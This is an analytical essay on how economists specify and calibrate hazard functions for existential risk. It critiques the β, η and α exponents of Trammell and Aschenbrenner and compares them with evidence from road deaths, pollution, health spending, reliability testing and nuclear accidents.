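With growth of 2% and γ = 1.5, the hazard rate falls by 1% a year, compared with 0.4% in the original simulation. The consumption share also shrinks much more slowly. With b = 1, the formula gives a share of about 3% in year 1,000 and about 1.5% in year 2,000, while in the original simulation the share shrinks by a factor of about 160,000 over the same period. Consumption growth therefore approaches 2% a year, compared with 0.8% in the original.

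The difference follows from the planner's condition for the best x, which sets the hazard rate equal to C^(1−γ) divided by the product of the value of the future and the elasticity in x. With redundancy, that elasticity is large and still growing, so the planner can give up less consumption for safety. C then grows faster, which makes C^(1−γ) shrink faster. Redundancy reaches a 1% decline because its elasticity has no upper limit, whereas the original function approaches that rate only as β goes to infinity.

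These results are encouraging, but they depend on an unlimited supply of safeguards that fail independently. At a consumption share of 1%, there are 99 safeguards per unit of consumption, and with b = 1 the chance that all of them fail together is about one in 10^43, which is implausibly small. Suppose instead that one dangerous failure in a thousand would defeat every safeguard at once. Safeguards beyond the first seven would then achieve very little, and the hazard rate would approach 0.001 × δ̄Ax. This is proportional to consumption, so society could make itself safer only by consuming less, and the chance of surviving forever would be zero. The shared weakness that causes this would be invisible at the levels of safety tried so far.

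The mechanism is pessimistic in another respect. Each safeguard protects only one unit of consumption, like the equipment in a single laboratory. As a result, doubling both consumption and safety goods doubles the hazard rate, a scale effect of 1, where Aschenbrenner's illustrative value is 0.1. If every safeguard protected all production at once, the hazard rate would be

δ = δ̄ C e^(−bH).

Society could then give up a constant 1% of its possible consumption, and the hazard rate would fall faster than exponentially because H grows exponentially. With safeguards that each cover only one unit, giving up the same share would make eventual catastrophe certain. Real safety measures presumably include both kinds, so the long-run result depends on which dangers only single-unit safeguards can prevent.

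### Approximation over a short range

A modeller without a mechanism can still defend the power function as an approximation. Any smooth curve looks straight if one examines a short enough piece of it. On logarithmic axes a straight line is a power function, so for technology levels near today's level A₀,

δ ≈ δ₀ (A/A₀)^α,

where δ₀ is today's hazard rate and α is today's elasticity, whatever the true function may be.

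This is correct, and it is enough for some purposes. For example, the simulated ten-year leap in technology lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011 when α is 1, by 0.0105 when α is 0.5, and by 0.0117 when α is 1.5. It is also enough for small changes in policy. With b = 1, the redundancy function has an elasticity of 3 at x = 0.5. If a society there lowers x by 10%, the hazard rate falls by 27.9%, and a power function with an exponent of 3 gives 27.1%.

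The approximation is inaccurate for large changes in x. If the same society lowers x from 0.5 to 0.05, the power function predicts that a thousandth of the hazard will remain. The true fraction is more than 600,000 times smaller.

The defence applies equally well to other functions. The next table compares a power function, an exponential function and a logarithmic function. All three have a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and an elasticity of 1 at today's level of technology.

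| Technology relative to today | Power function | Exponential | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.110% | 0.111% | 0.110% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.27% | 0.17% |
| 10 | 1% | 810% | 0.33% |
| 100 | 10% | About 10^42 % | 0.56% |

Measurements made near today's level of technology could not distinguish these functions, since they differ by less than 1% when technology has grown by 10%. But over many doublings of technology, even a slow drift in the elasticity causes a large error. Suppose α is 1 today and rises by 0.1 with each doubling. Assuming a constant α of 1 would then underestimate the hazard rate by about 3% after one doubling, which takes 35 years at 2% growth, and by a factor of 32 after ten.

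Conclusions about survival depend on how the hazard function behaves under conditions far from today's. Most of the remaining risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation comes more than a century from now, when technology is at least seven times as advanced as today. Whether total risk is finite depends on what happens as A grows without limit and x approaches zero. They note that changing the hazard function near x = 1 does not affect long-run policy or risk, which depend on its shape near x = 0. This is reassuring for someone who worries about how the model describes the present, but it also means that observations of a society like ours, which still consumes nearly everything it can, have almost no bearing on the long-run result.

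A better version of the defence starts from x = 0 instead of from today. Suppose that for a given technology the hazard rate is zero when society consumes nothing, and that near this point one can write it as a series,

δ = c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³ + …

As x shrinks, the first nonzero term outweighs all the later ones, so the hazard rate approaches a power function with a whole-number exponent. With k independent layers of protection, that exponent is k. This would justify a constant β at small x, where the long-run results depend on it, although the exponent there could be very different from today's.

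Many plausible functions still fail the test. If some danger would remain however much society gave up, δ is not zero at x = 0, and its elasticity falls to zero as x does. With redundant safeguards, every coefficient in the series is zero, because e^(−b/x) shrinks faster than any power of x as x approaches zero. Even if β settled at a whole number for each technology level A, that number could change as A grows, and in these models the planner lets x approach zero only as A grows without limit.

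## Estimating the exponents

A mechanism can suggest the form of a hazard function, but a modeller must still estimate the exponents. The only published calibration of β is about a page long and appears in an appendix by Trammell and Aschenbrenner. It relies on a single estimate, from Shulman and Thornley, of what safety spending could achieve.

### From a budget to β

Shulman and Thornley list measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect these measures together to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive an exponent from these estimates in four steps.

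1. The spending leaves 1 − 0.1/1.85 = 0.946 of the original risk.
2. The world consumes about $72.5 trillion a year. With growth of 2% and an interest rate of 5%, ten years of consumption have a present value of 72.5 × (1 − e^(−0.3))/0.03, or about $626 trillion.
3. $400 billion is 0.064% of that, so the consumption share x falls from 1 to 0.99936.
4. β is then the solution to 0.99936^β = 0.946, which is log(0.946)/log(0.99936), or about 87.

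They treat this as a lower bound because it uses an upper bound on the cost and a lower bound on the benefit. If β were 87 at every level of x, safety would be very cheap.

| Consumption given up | Hazard removed if β = 2 | Hazard removed if β = 87 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.064% | 0.13% | 5.4% |
| 0.8% | 1.6% | 50% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 19% | 99.99% |

Halving the hazard would cost about $575 billion a year. With β = 2, the value in the simulation, it would cost 29% of world consumption. If β were 2, the original budget of $400 billion would lower the decade's risk by 0.0024 percentage points, about a fortieth of the reduction that Shulman and Thornley regard as a minimum.

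### The planner with a β of 87

The next table uses 87 in the formulas for long-run growth and keeps the simulation's other parameters (α = 1, γ = 1.5 and growth of 2%).

| Long-run change per year | β = 2 | β = 87 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption share | −1.2% | −0.03% |
| Consumption | +0.8% | +1.97% |
| Hazard rate | −0.4% | −0.98% |

The planner would also start spending on safety much earlier. In the original simulation, this spending begins about 25 years from now. With β = 87 and the same δ̄, the planner already gives up about 0.5% of consumption in 1949, the first simulated year. If the model is run backwards at 2% growth, spending begins and the hazard rate peaks in about 1938, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon. Today the planner would give up about 3.5% of consumption, or $2.5 trillion a year. The hazard rate would be about 0.005% a year instead of 0.1%, and the chance of surviving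 from now on would be above 99% instead of 65%.

The real world did not follow this path. One explanation is that policy is very far from optimal, as Shulman and Thornley believe. Another is that the estimate of 87 is wrong, or is right only for the first small sacrifice. Under the simulation's other assumptions, a planner would tolerate a hazard rate of 0.1% today only if β were about 4 or less. The present hazard rate, optimal policy and the spending estimate are therefore inconsistent with one another.

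### How much the inputs matter

The 0.1-point figure is Shulman and Thornley's judgment. To support it, they ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this "a low bar" and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. Their cost figure also errs on the high side, since the items they price add up to $319.6 billion.

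The baseline of 1.85% is the chance of an event that kills at least five billion people, which humanity might survive, although Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe it as the chance of an existential catastrophe. It combines Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The first two are estimates of existential risk, but the third is the chance of the war itself, and Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only about 0.1%.

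Estimating β requires a figure for the baseline risk, although Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that they can stay agnostic about the size of the risk because β depends only on the proportion that the spending removes. The estimated reduction is in percentage points, so it has to be divided by the baseline to get that proportion.

The baseline is also a minimum, and a higher baseline makes β smaller. Ord's 10% for AI is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 multiplied by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Someone who thinks its arrival this century is practically certain should use 20%, which raises the ten-year baseline to 3.0%. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* lists lower forecasts from a tournament in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put the total risk of extinction at 1% or less. Domain experts in the same tournament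 put the risk from AI alone as high as 3%.

| Input changed | Estimate of β |
|---|---|
| None | 87 |
| Cost of $319.6 billion | 109 |
| Risk reduction of 0.5 points | 493 |
| Baseline risk of 3.0% | 53 |
| Baseline risk of 0.3% | 635 |

With a baseline below 0.1% the calculation breaks down, because the spending would have to remove more risk than there is.

The estimate also depends on which items are on the spending list. About 94% of the itemised spending goes to pandemics, which account for roughly a sixth of the baseline risk, while 3% goes to AI, which accounts for more than half. A different list with the same total cost would give a different β, and Shulman and Thornley expect some items to be much better value than others. If governments bought the best items first, the measured elasticity would fall as they worked down the list, which is inconsistent with a constant β.

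Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw a more cautious conclusion from the same figures. They argue that safety efforts have diminishing returns, at least over some range, so that the hazard rate is convex in x there. If the hazard rate were linear or concave in x, giving up 0.064% of consumption could remove at most 0.064% of the hazard, because giving up all consumption cannot remove more than all of the hazard. The estimated reduction is 5.4%, so the curve must be convex somewhere.

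They add that this would hold even if the estimate were off by three orders of magnitude. But their figures of 5.4% and 0.064% differ only by a factor of 85, so the argument would fail if the spending were a thousand times less effective than they assume. Even with the more optimistic 0.5 points, the factor would be only about 420. An 85-fold margin is still large, and convexity is the best-supported result of the exercise.

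### The same evidence as an elasticity in spending

The older hazard function contains safety spending H raised to the power −η, so one can try to estimate η from the same budget. This requires a number that the calibration of β never used, namely how much the world already spends. Ord's estimate was $100 million a year. The proposed measures would add about $40 billion a year, a 401-fold increase, and η is then

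−log(0.946)/log(401) ≈ 0.009.

But $100 million is probably far too low. If current safety spending is $40 billion a year, the programme doubles it, and η is about 0.08. In his simulation, Aschenbrenner aims for about 5% of workers to be producing safety goods today. If those workers are as productive as the rest, safety spending is about $3.8 trillion a year, and another $40 billion increases it by about 1%.

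| Existing safety spending per year | Increase from another $40 billion | Estimate of η |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 401-fold | 0.009 |
| $40 billion | Twofold | 0.08 |
| $400 billion | 10% | 0.58 |
| $3.8 trillion | 1% | 5.3 |

Estimates of η therefore vary by a factor of almost 600 depending on what counts as safety spending, even if the estimate of what the programme would achieve stays the same. The illustrative value of 0.3 lies inside this range, but so does almost any other value an economist might choose.

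β avoids this problem because the world consumes nearly everything it can. Whether existing safety spending is $100 million or $40 billion, x is above 0.999, and it hardly matters where the calculation starts. The price is a very strong assumption about larger programmes. With a constant β, each further 0.064% of consumption removes at least another 5.4% of the remaining hazard. With a constant η, each further 5.4% requires spending to grow by the same multiple as before.

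| Function fitted to the estimate | Hazard removed by a programme ten times as large | Hazard removed by giving up 5% of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| β = 87 | 43% | 99% |
| η = 0.08, starting from $40 billion | 17% | 30% |
| η = 0.009, starting from $100 million | 7% | 9% |

In the second row, halving the hazard would take about $227 trillion a year, more than three times what the world consumes.

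The choice can determine whether survival is possible. Aschenbrenner shows that no policy can prevent an eventual catastrophe in his model if (ε − η)/η is larger than the percentage by which output per person eventually rises for each 1% rise in population. He cites a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 for that percentage. With his ε of 0.4 and an η of 0.08, the ratio is 4, which is above that range, so catastrophe is unavoidable. In the newer model, with β = 87, humanity almost certainly survives. Both results are based on the same $400 billion and 0.1 percentage points.

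Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the elasticity itself. He thinks it plausible that if everyone spent 1% more on reducing the risk, the probability of extinction would fall by at least 0.01%, an elasticity of at least 0.01. He offers this as a back-of-the-envelope number, and its closeness to the value in the first row for η is probably a coincidence.

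For his main results, Jones assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of the risk from AI, and that spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate half of this removable risk. The removable risk falls exponentially as spending rises, so the elasticity is not constant. In his baseline, the elasticity is about 0.03 when society spends 1% of GDP each year for ten years, peaks at 0.28 at 18% of GDP, and falls towards zero as spending rises further. At the optimal level of spending, it ranges from 0.058 to 0.70 across his scenarios.

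For the first small share of income given up, his baseline corresponds to a β of about 3.5, compared with 87 from Shulman and Thornley. A given share of income therefore buys roughly 24 times as much safety in their estimate as in his. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference between the risks, since he considers only AI and their spending goes mostly toward reducing pandemic risk, but neither number comes from data.

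### What history suggests about ε, η and α

In his 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner infers that ε is larger than η because danger has arguably grown manyfold over the past century even though safety's share of output has not fallen. As evidence of the danger, he quotes a passage about the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to express how close it thinks humanity is to disaster. The clock stood at two minutes to midnight when he wrote, and there was no need for such a clock before 1945. He thinks safety's share has risen, because nuclear disarmament, climate policy and research on AI safety all began within the last century.

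This argument supports a sign, but it cannot supply a size. The clock records the opinion of a panel, and there is no formula for turning minutes to midnight into a yearly probability. Even perfect figures for the start and end of the century would not be enough. Suppose that the hazard rate and consumption both rose tenfold while safety output rose a hundredfold. The function then requires

ε = 1 + 2η,

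which holds for ε = 1.6 and η = 0.3, or for ε = 3 and η = 1. If safety output started so close to zero that it rose a millionfold, the condition becomes ε = 1 + 6η.

Aschenbrenner's illustrative exponents fit this history poorly, though he does not claim to have taken them from it and says that his simulation is not a formal calibration. With ε = 0.4 and η = 0.3, an economy that grows tenfold and keeps its safety share constant becomes only 26% more dangerous. That is well short of a manyfold increase, and the rise would be even smaller if the safety share grew.

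A rising hazard rate provides similar evidence about α in the newer function. If society has given up almost nothing for safety, α equals the log change in the hazard rate divided by the log change in technology. In the simulation, technology today is about 4.5 times its 1949 level.

| Rise in the hazard rate since 1949 | Implied α |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Twofold | 0.46 |
| Tenfold | 1.5 |
| A hundredfold | 3.1 |

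The estimate of α also depends on the starting date. The man-made hazard was practically zero in 1700, so a calculation that begins then can give an arbitrarily large α if the hazard assumed for that year is small enough. If that hazard was exactly zero, no power function fits.

An error in β also causes an error in the estimate of α, because past safety efforts have offset some of the danger that technology added. Suppose that the hazard rate has risen tenfold since 1949 and that society now gives up 1% of its possible consumption for safety. With β = 2, that sacrifice hardly reduces the hazard, and α is still about 1.5. With β = 87, it has removed 58% of the hazard, so technology must have raised the hazard more than tenfold, and α is 2.1. Survival depends on whether β is larger than α. A β of 87 is larger than every α in the table, and a β of 2 is larger than all but the one in the last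 row.

### Expert judgments about AI

Gan fits the productivity of safety research to expert judgments. This parameter is not an exponent of a power function, but the method shows what a modeller can learn from experts when there are no data. The judgments come from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and policy proposals for advanced AI. In the group's example, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. The chance of losing control of AI during that time is 75% at full speed, but about 40% if outside assessors limit the risk that each company may take.

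These probabilities are so high that Gan has to convert them into cumulative hazards before comparing them. A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and 40% corresponds to 0.511. The fall is 63%, although the probability falls by only 47%. (For the 1.85% above, the same conversion would change β only from 87 to 88.)

Gan then treats the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research keeps its usual share of a fixed amount of computing power. Waiting adds 0.018 to cumulative hazard, so the knowledge gained in the pause has to reduce the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. Each month of research must cut the remaining later hazard by 8.3%.

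That figure depends heavily on the judgments behind it. The same method would give 3.6% a month if the regulation cut the risk to 60% instead of 40%, and 14.5% if it cut the risk to 20%. Treating the regulation as a pause is Gan's assumption. With a six-month pause and the same 40%, each month of research would have to remove about 16%. Gan says that the scenario's numbers are not estimates and that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard.

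The AI Futures Project judged the risk both with and without the regulation, so the ratio of the two risks comes from one group's judgment. This is an advantage over the calibration of β, which divides one group's estimate by another's. But a modeller who wanted a constant elasticity would still have to assume a starting level of safety knowledge. The elasticity of the hazard rate with respect to knowledge would be about 1.5 if useful safety knowledge before the pause equalled one year of research, and 5.7 if it equalled five years.

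### Why the record cannot settle it

An economist could estimate the elasticity of traffic deaths with respect to road spending by comparing countries and years. This method does not work for extinction, which would strike every country at once. The whole world therefore provides only one observation each year, and so far no extinction has occurred. Shulman and Thornley accept that they cannot use frequencies even for the milder kind of catastrophe they consider, because none has happened. They rely instead on near misses, statistical extrapolation and trends in technology.

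Survival so far is very weak evidence about α. Suppose that the hazard rate is 0.1% today, that technology has grown by 2% a year since 1949, and that nobody has given up anything for safety. The chance of surviving those 75 years was 92.8% if α is 0, 96.2% if α is 1 and 98.4% if α is 3. Someone who initially thought 0 and 3 equally likely would now favour 3 by about 51 to 49.

A researcher who could experiment on the set of similar worlds that Shulman and Thornley describe could give half of them the $400 billion programme. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 1.85% to 1.75% at the usual level of statistical significance, the researcher would need about 280,000 worlds in each group. That would measure the slope at one point. Testing whether the elasticity is constant would take further groups with much larger programmes.

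Our one history is also hard to interpret because consumption, technology, population and spending on safety all rose together. A trend in the hazard rate could be due to any of them. A century of rising danger would fit Thorstad's view that technology drives the main risks, Aschenbrenner's view that consumption does, and Shulman's concern about arms races. If rivalry rather than wealth produced the nuclear arsenals, a regression on consumption would still include their effect in the estimate of ε.

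Finally, researchers can only observe a history in which humanity has survived, whether the hazard rate was high or low. If they account for this by considering only worlds that still contain researchers, even the slight support for α = 3 disappears. Philosophers disagree about whether to reason this way, but the disagreement matters little here because the evidence was very weak even before this adjustment.

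Counting near misses does not fully avoid the problem. Suppose that crises arrive at random and that each has some fixed chance of ending civilisation. Survivors who count ten crises might live in a world where about ten were expected, each with a 1% chance of being fatal, or in one where twenty were expected, each with a 50% chance. The first world had a 90% chance of lasting this long and the second about one in 22,000, yet survivors in both would on average count about ten. They therefore cannot infer from the count alone how dangerous each crisis was. To estimate that, they have to study the crises in detail and judge how close each one came to ending civilisation.

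Judgment is therefore the only source of numbers for now, but researchers could use it better. Each estimate of β or η above comes from a programme of only one size, which is enough to calculate an exponent but not to test whether it is constant. Researchers could start by asking the same experts about a programme ten times as large. If the experts accept the original estimate, an answer near 43% would favour a constant β of 87, and an answer near 17% would favour a constant η of 0.08 with $40 billion of existing spending.

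## Evidence from dangers that can be counted

Unlike extinction, smaller dangers leave records. Thousands of people die on the roads every day, and nuclear power stations have accidents most years. Researchers have compared the numbers of these deaths and accidents with income, spending and experience. If constant elasticities were common among these dangers, they would be a reasonable first guess for existential risk too.

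### The hazard function and the observed path

A hazard function gives the risk at a given level of technology and safety effort. A historical record can have a very different shape, because it shows the risk people faced after they had decided how much effort to make.

Take the function δ = δ̄A^αx^β with α = 1 and β = 2, and suppose that people let x shrink in proportion to A^(−m). The record will then show

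δ ∝ A^(α−βm).

The observed elasticity is 1 if m is 0, zero if m is 0.5, and −0.2 if m is 0.6. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the slope is 1 before the turning point and −0.2 long after it. The hazard rate rises and then falls, following an existential risk Kuznets curve, even though the hazard function is an exact power function throughout. A rise and fall in observed hazard rates therefore doesn't rule out a power function.

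A straight line on logarithmic axes doesn't prove that the hazard function has a constant elasticity, because the planner's response can also produce such a line. With redundant safeguards, the elasticity in x grows without limit as x shrinks, but the planner's response makes the hazard rate fall at a constant rate of g(γ−1) in the long run. If γ = 1.5, plotting the hazard rate against technology on these axes gives a straight line with a slope of −0.5.

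To learn about the hazard function itself, a researcher needs either a change in technology or safety effort that was not a response to the danger, or a physical cause that can be measured directly, such as traffic speed. *Interval Prediction of Annual Average Daily Traffic on Local Roads* (2025) uses a result from Rune Elvik and colleagues, who found that the number of collisions varies approximately as a power of speed. For deaths the exponent is roughly 4, so a 10% cut in speed prevents about a third of them. In a later re-analysis, Elvik found that the exponent was higher on fast roads than on slow ones, and that an exponential function fitted better. The elasticity of even this unusually well-measured hazard function is therefore constant only over modest changes in speed.

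### Road deaths and income

In 1949 the British statistician R. J. Smeed compared 20 countries and proposed a power law for road deaths:

deaths per vehicle = 0.0003 × (vehicles per person)^(−2/3).

Multiplying both sides by vehicles per person gives

deaths per person = 0.0003 × (vehicles per person)^(1/3).

Doubling the number of vehicles per person should therefore always raise deaths per person by 26%. At 600 vehicles per 1,000 people, a typical level for a rich country in the late 1990s, the formula predicts 25 deaths a year per 100,000 people. The actual figure for rich countries in 2000 was about 12.

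That figure comes from Kopits and Cropper (2003), *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2005. They used 2,200 yearly observations from 88 countries between 1963 and 1999. They gave each country its own baseline in the regression so that lasting differences in how countries record deaths would not distort the result. They estimated a separate elasticity for each of ten income brackets.

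| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Elasticity of road deaths per person in income |
|---|---|
| Below 938 | 1.25 |
| 938–1,395 | 1.06 |
| 1,395–2,043 | 0.33 |
| 2,043–3,045 | 0.77 |
| 3,045–4,065 | 0.70 |
| 4,065–6,095 | 0.39 |
| 6,095–8,592 | 0.07 |
| 8,592–10,894 | −0.54 |
| 10,894–13,234 | −1.34 |
| Above 13,234 | −1.00 |

Traffic deaths per person peak at an income of about $8,600, which Resources' *Traffic Death Around the World* compares to that of most European countries in the early 1970s. Deaths rise with income before that peak and fall after it, so no single exponent could describe the curve.

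Even with so much data, the estimates depend on how the regression treats time. The peak ranges from about $4,800 to $10,800 across Kopits and Cropper's eight specifications. The elasticity in the richest bracket is −1.00 if each region's time trend flattens out, but −0.52 if the trend is steady.

Dividing the income elasticity of deaths per vehicle by that of vehicles per person gives a local version of Smeed's exponent. At incomes of around $4,500 it is about −0.6, close to his −2/3. Above about $13,700 it is about −6, because deaths per vehicle keep falling while the number of vehicles hardly grows. The −6 is imprecise, but even the top of the margin of error for vehicle growth would give −2.5. Smeed's law seems to have fit countries well while they were still acquiring cars.

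Much of the fall in traffic deaths reflects efforts to reduce the danger. Cropper and Kopits (2008), in *Why Have Traffic Fatalities Declined in Industrialised Countries?*, studied 32 countries from 1963 to 2002 and attributed the downward part of the curve mainly to better safety for pedestrians. Resources' *Declining Traffic Fatalities* adds that reductions in alcohol abuse and better medical services came from explicit decisions about resources. But some of the fall needed no safety policy, because as people grow richer, more of them travel in vehicles instead of walking, and they replace motorcycles with cars.

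The elasticity of −1 in the richest bracket therefore describes a path along which safety spending rises with income. A modeller who put it into a hazard function and then added a planner who spends more on safety as incomes rise would count the same response twice.

According to *American society keeps a lid on the number of deaths from guns* (2024), deaths from car accidents in the United States fluctuated around 22.5 per 100,000 people for more than half a century from the mid-1920s, although cars became faster and far more numerous. The paper interprets this as a kind of self-regulation. If so, we can infer little from the observed elasticity of zero about how dangerous cars would have been without it. New safety standards, including compulsory seat belts in new cars from 1968, largely removed a peak in the late 1960s.

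Forecasting from such a path is risky, because the response can change. Kopits and Cropper predicted that the worldwide death rate would rise from 13.0 per 100,000 in 2000 to 17.4 in 2020. *American society keeps a lid on the number of deaths from guns* reports that it stayed fairly constant, at around 18, from 2000 to 2016. The levels differ partly because researchers make different allowances for unreported deaths, but the predicted rise had not appeared by 2016. In China, where Kopits and Cropper expected deaths to increase by 92% over the two decades, the recorded death rate peaked in 2002. They had warned that their forecast assumed no change in policy. Even so, models of existential risk extrapolate over centuries, and this forecast went wrong in less than twenty years for one of the best-documented dangers.

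### Pollution and income

The hump in road deaths resembles the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as income grows. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger made this pattern famous in the 1990s. Kopits and Cropper note that road deaths peak within the range of incomes at which Grossman and Krueger found peaks for common air and water pollutants.

The pollution curve has since attracted serious statistical criticism. One problem is that the estimated peak depends on which countries are included. David Stern and Michael Common (2001) estimated the curve for sulphur emissions. Using only rich countries, they found a peak at an income of about $9,000, which most countries could be expected to reach within decades. When they used the whole world, the peak moved to about $100,000, far above any income in the data, so the curve rose across the entire observed range.

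Another problem is that income and emissions both follow long trends. Two trending series can appear strongly related in an ordinary regression even if neither affects the other, and adding the square of income makes this worse. Roger Perman and David Stern (2003) applied tests designed for trending data to sulphur emissions and found that the long-run relationship differed between countries and was not hump-shaped in many of them. Any regression of existential risk on technology would be open to the same problem.

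This evidence does not rule out the power function that Stokey used for pollution. In her model, pollution rises and then falls with income, even with a power function, because people respond to pollution as they grow richer. If some pollutant does not follow this pattern, the response may have been weak or late, and the technical relationship between production and emissions could still be a power function.

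Evidence for a hump is also stronger for pollutants that harm people nearby than for carbon dioxide. A city that cleans up its smoke gets most of the benefit, while a country that cuts its carbon emissions gets only a small part. Rich countries can also import goods from places that tolerate more pollution, which lowers emissions at home without lowering the world's total. Existential risk is more like carbon dioxide in both respects. I therefore give the carbon record more weight than the smoke record when judging whether wealth alone will make humanity safe.

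### Mortality and health spending

Medical data come closer to a measurement of η, the elasticity of the hazard rate with respect to safety spending. Hall and Jones estimated the exponents in their mortality function from American data for 1950 to 2000. The elasticities range from 0.25 to 0.40 for the very young and the middle-aged, but the elasticity is only 0.042 for the oldest group. Aschenbrenner's illustrative η of 0.3 would be ordinary for the middle-aged and very high for the old.

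Hall and Jones had to separate the effect of health care from everything else that lowered mortality, such as less smoking and cleaner air. They assumed that technical progress and extra health resources together explain two thirds of the decline in each age group. The estimated elasticity is proportional to that fraction, so every elasticity is a quarter lower if health care explains only half the decline, a case they also consider.

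Directly comparing places with high and low spending can also mislead, because doctors spend more where people are sicker, which can make spending look useless even when it saves lives. Governments presumably also spend more on preventing catastrophes when they are more frightened, so a simple regression of existential risk on safety spending could give η the wrong sign.

Hall and Jones assume that the elasticity stayed constant within each age group as spending grew. For each group, they fit an intercept and a slope to 11 observations, five years apart. Spending and health both rose over the period, so many other smooth curves would fit about as well. For the population as a whole, the elasticity probably falls as spending grows, because a growing share of people survive to ages at which medicine is less effective.

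These estimates also show that η and β cannot both be constant. If mortality varies as H^(−η), and H is the share 1 − x of total resources, its elasticity in x is

ηx/(1 − x).

Health's share of American spending rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. If η was constant at 0.3, then β, the elasticity in x, fell from 5.5 to 1.6. For β to have stayed constant, η would have had to more than triple. An economist with reliable data on spending and mortality could test which was closer to constant, but Hall and Jones's method assumes that η is constant.

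### Failure rates and testing

Engineers have used a power law for learning since 1964, when James Duane of General Electric plotted the failure rates of several products against total hours of testing. On logarithmic axes the points lay close to falling straight lines. Larry Crow later turned the pattern into a statistical model for the US Army. If T₁ is the time by which engineers expect one failure, the expected number of failures by time T is

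(T/T₁)^(1−q),

and the failure rate falls in proportion to T^(−q). The exponent q usually lies between about 0.3 and 0.6.

Suppose that T₁ is 100 hours and q is 0.4. Between 100 and 10,000 hours of testing, the failure rate falls to about a sixth of what it was. Engineers can expect about 15 failures in that time, and they lower the rate by finding and fixing the cause of each one. The power law therefore describes the combined result of the machine's faults and the engineers' repairs. The failure rate would follow a different path if the repairs stopped, so this is another path that includes a response.

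If the usual range of q, below 1, applies to existential risk, the expected number of failures grows without limit as testing continues. The total grows more slowly with each hour, but the chance of never having a failure is zero. Running the tests faster would not help, because the formula depends on total hours of testing, not on how many years they take. Society would have a chance of lasting for ever only if learning were far more effective than in an ordinary engineering programme, or if society eventually stopped running the risk.

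### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear power is probably the best test of whether learning continues over decades. Its accidents are rare and sometimes enormous, and every reactor adds to the industry's shared experience.

The first difficulty is deciding whether to count total incidents or incidents per reactor. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports an average of 0.55 civil nuclear incidents a year in the industry's early period, 3.6 a year between the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and slightly more than two a year afterwards. The annual total therefore rose and then fell, but the number of reactors grew quickly until about 1990, and the rate per reactor fell. The rate per reactor is the right measure of a single plant's safety. If any accident could end civilisation, the total would matter, and it can rise while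 every plant is becoming safer.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents and studied the rate of those that cost at least $20 million. A single trend fitted to 1970–2014 shows this rate falling by about 5% a year. If technology grew by 2% a year, a constant elasticity of about −2.5 would produce the same decline.

A one-time drop in the accident rate fits the record better than a steady decline. When Wheatley and colleagues allowed a break at Chernobyl, they found a large drop around 1986 and no statistically significant trend on either side of it. They expected the rate to remain at 0.2% to 0.3% per reactor a year. The two descriptions look fairly similar on a graph of the past but imply very different long-run totals. With 388 reactors, the steady decline would mean about 14 more such accidents in all future time, while a constant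 rate would mean about one a year for as long as the reactors run.

Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, measured experience directly, as the total years all reactors had operated. Between 1963 and 2010 this total grew from 96 to 14,704 reactor-years, while the yearly chance of an accident or incident at a reactor fell from 1% to 0.4%. A power function through these two points has an exponent of −0.18, which in magnitude is well below Duane's usual range.

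In Rose and Sweeting's model, however, the later accident rate falls exponentially with experience instead of following a power function, so its elasticity is about −0.05 at 1,000 reactor-years and −0.8 at 14,704. If experience doubled again, the power function would predict a further fall of 12%, and the exponential function a fall of 55%. They also analysed a shorter list of more serious incidents, 16 in all, and found no evidence of learning. All of these results are uncertain because operators and regulators do not publish every incident.

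Severe nuclear accidents may also follow a different pattern from ordinary ones. Wheatley and colleagues found that the median cost of an accident fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, while very large losses became more common relative to moderate ones. They estimate that in the later period, about one in 30 accidents costing more than $20 million would cost more than $10 billion. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost of the 174 accidents they studied. The four largest radiation releases also form a separate cluster, far above what the pattern of smaller releases would predict. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that once an accident passes a certain size, failures may cascade out of control.

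Better reporting of small accidents could explain part of the fall in the median. If safety measures mainly prevent moderate accidents, an elasticity estimated from all accidents will overstate their effect on the worst ones. This is a serious problem for extrapolating from small disasters to extinction.

Full core damage, in which the nuclear fuel melts, is too rare to show a trend. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five cases in about 15,000 reactor-years, three of them at Fukushima. Its 95% confidence interval for the average rate runs from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 per reactor-year. Rose and Sweeting count Fukushima as a single accident because one earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

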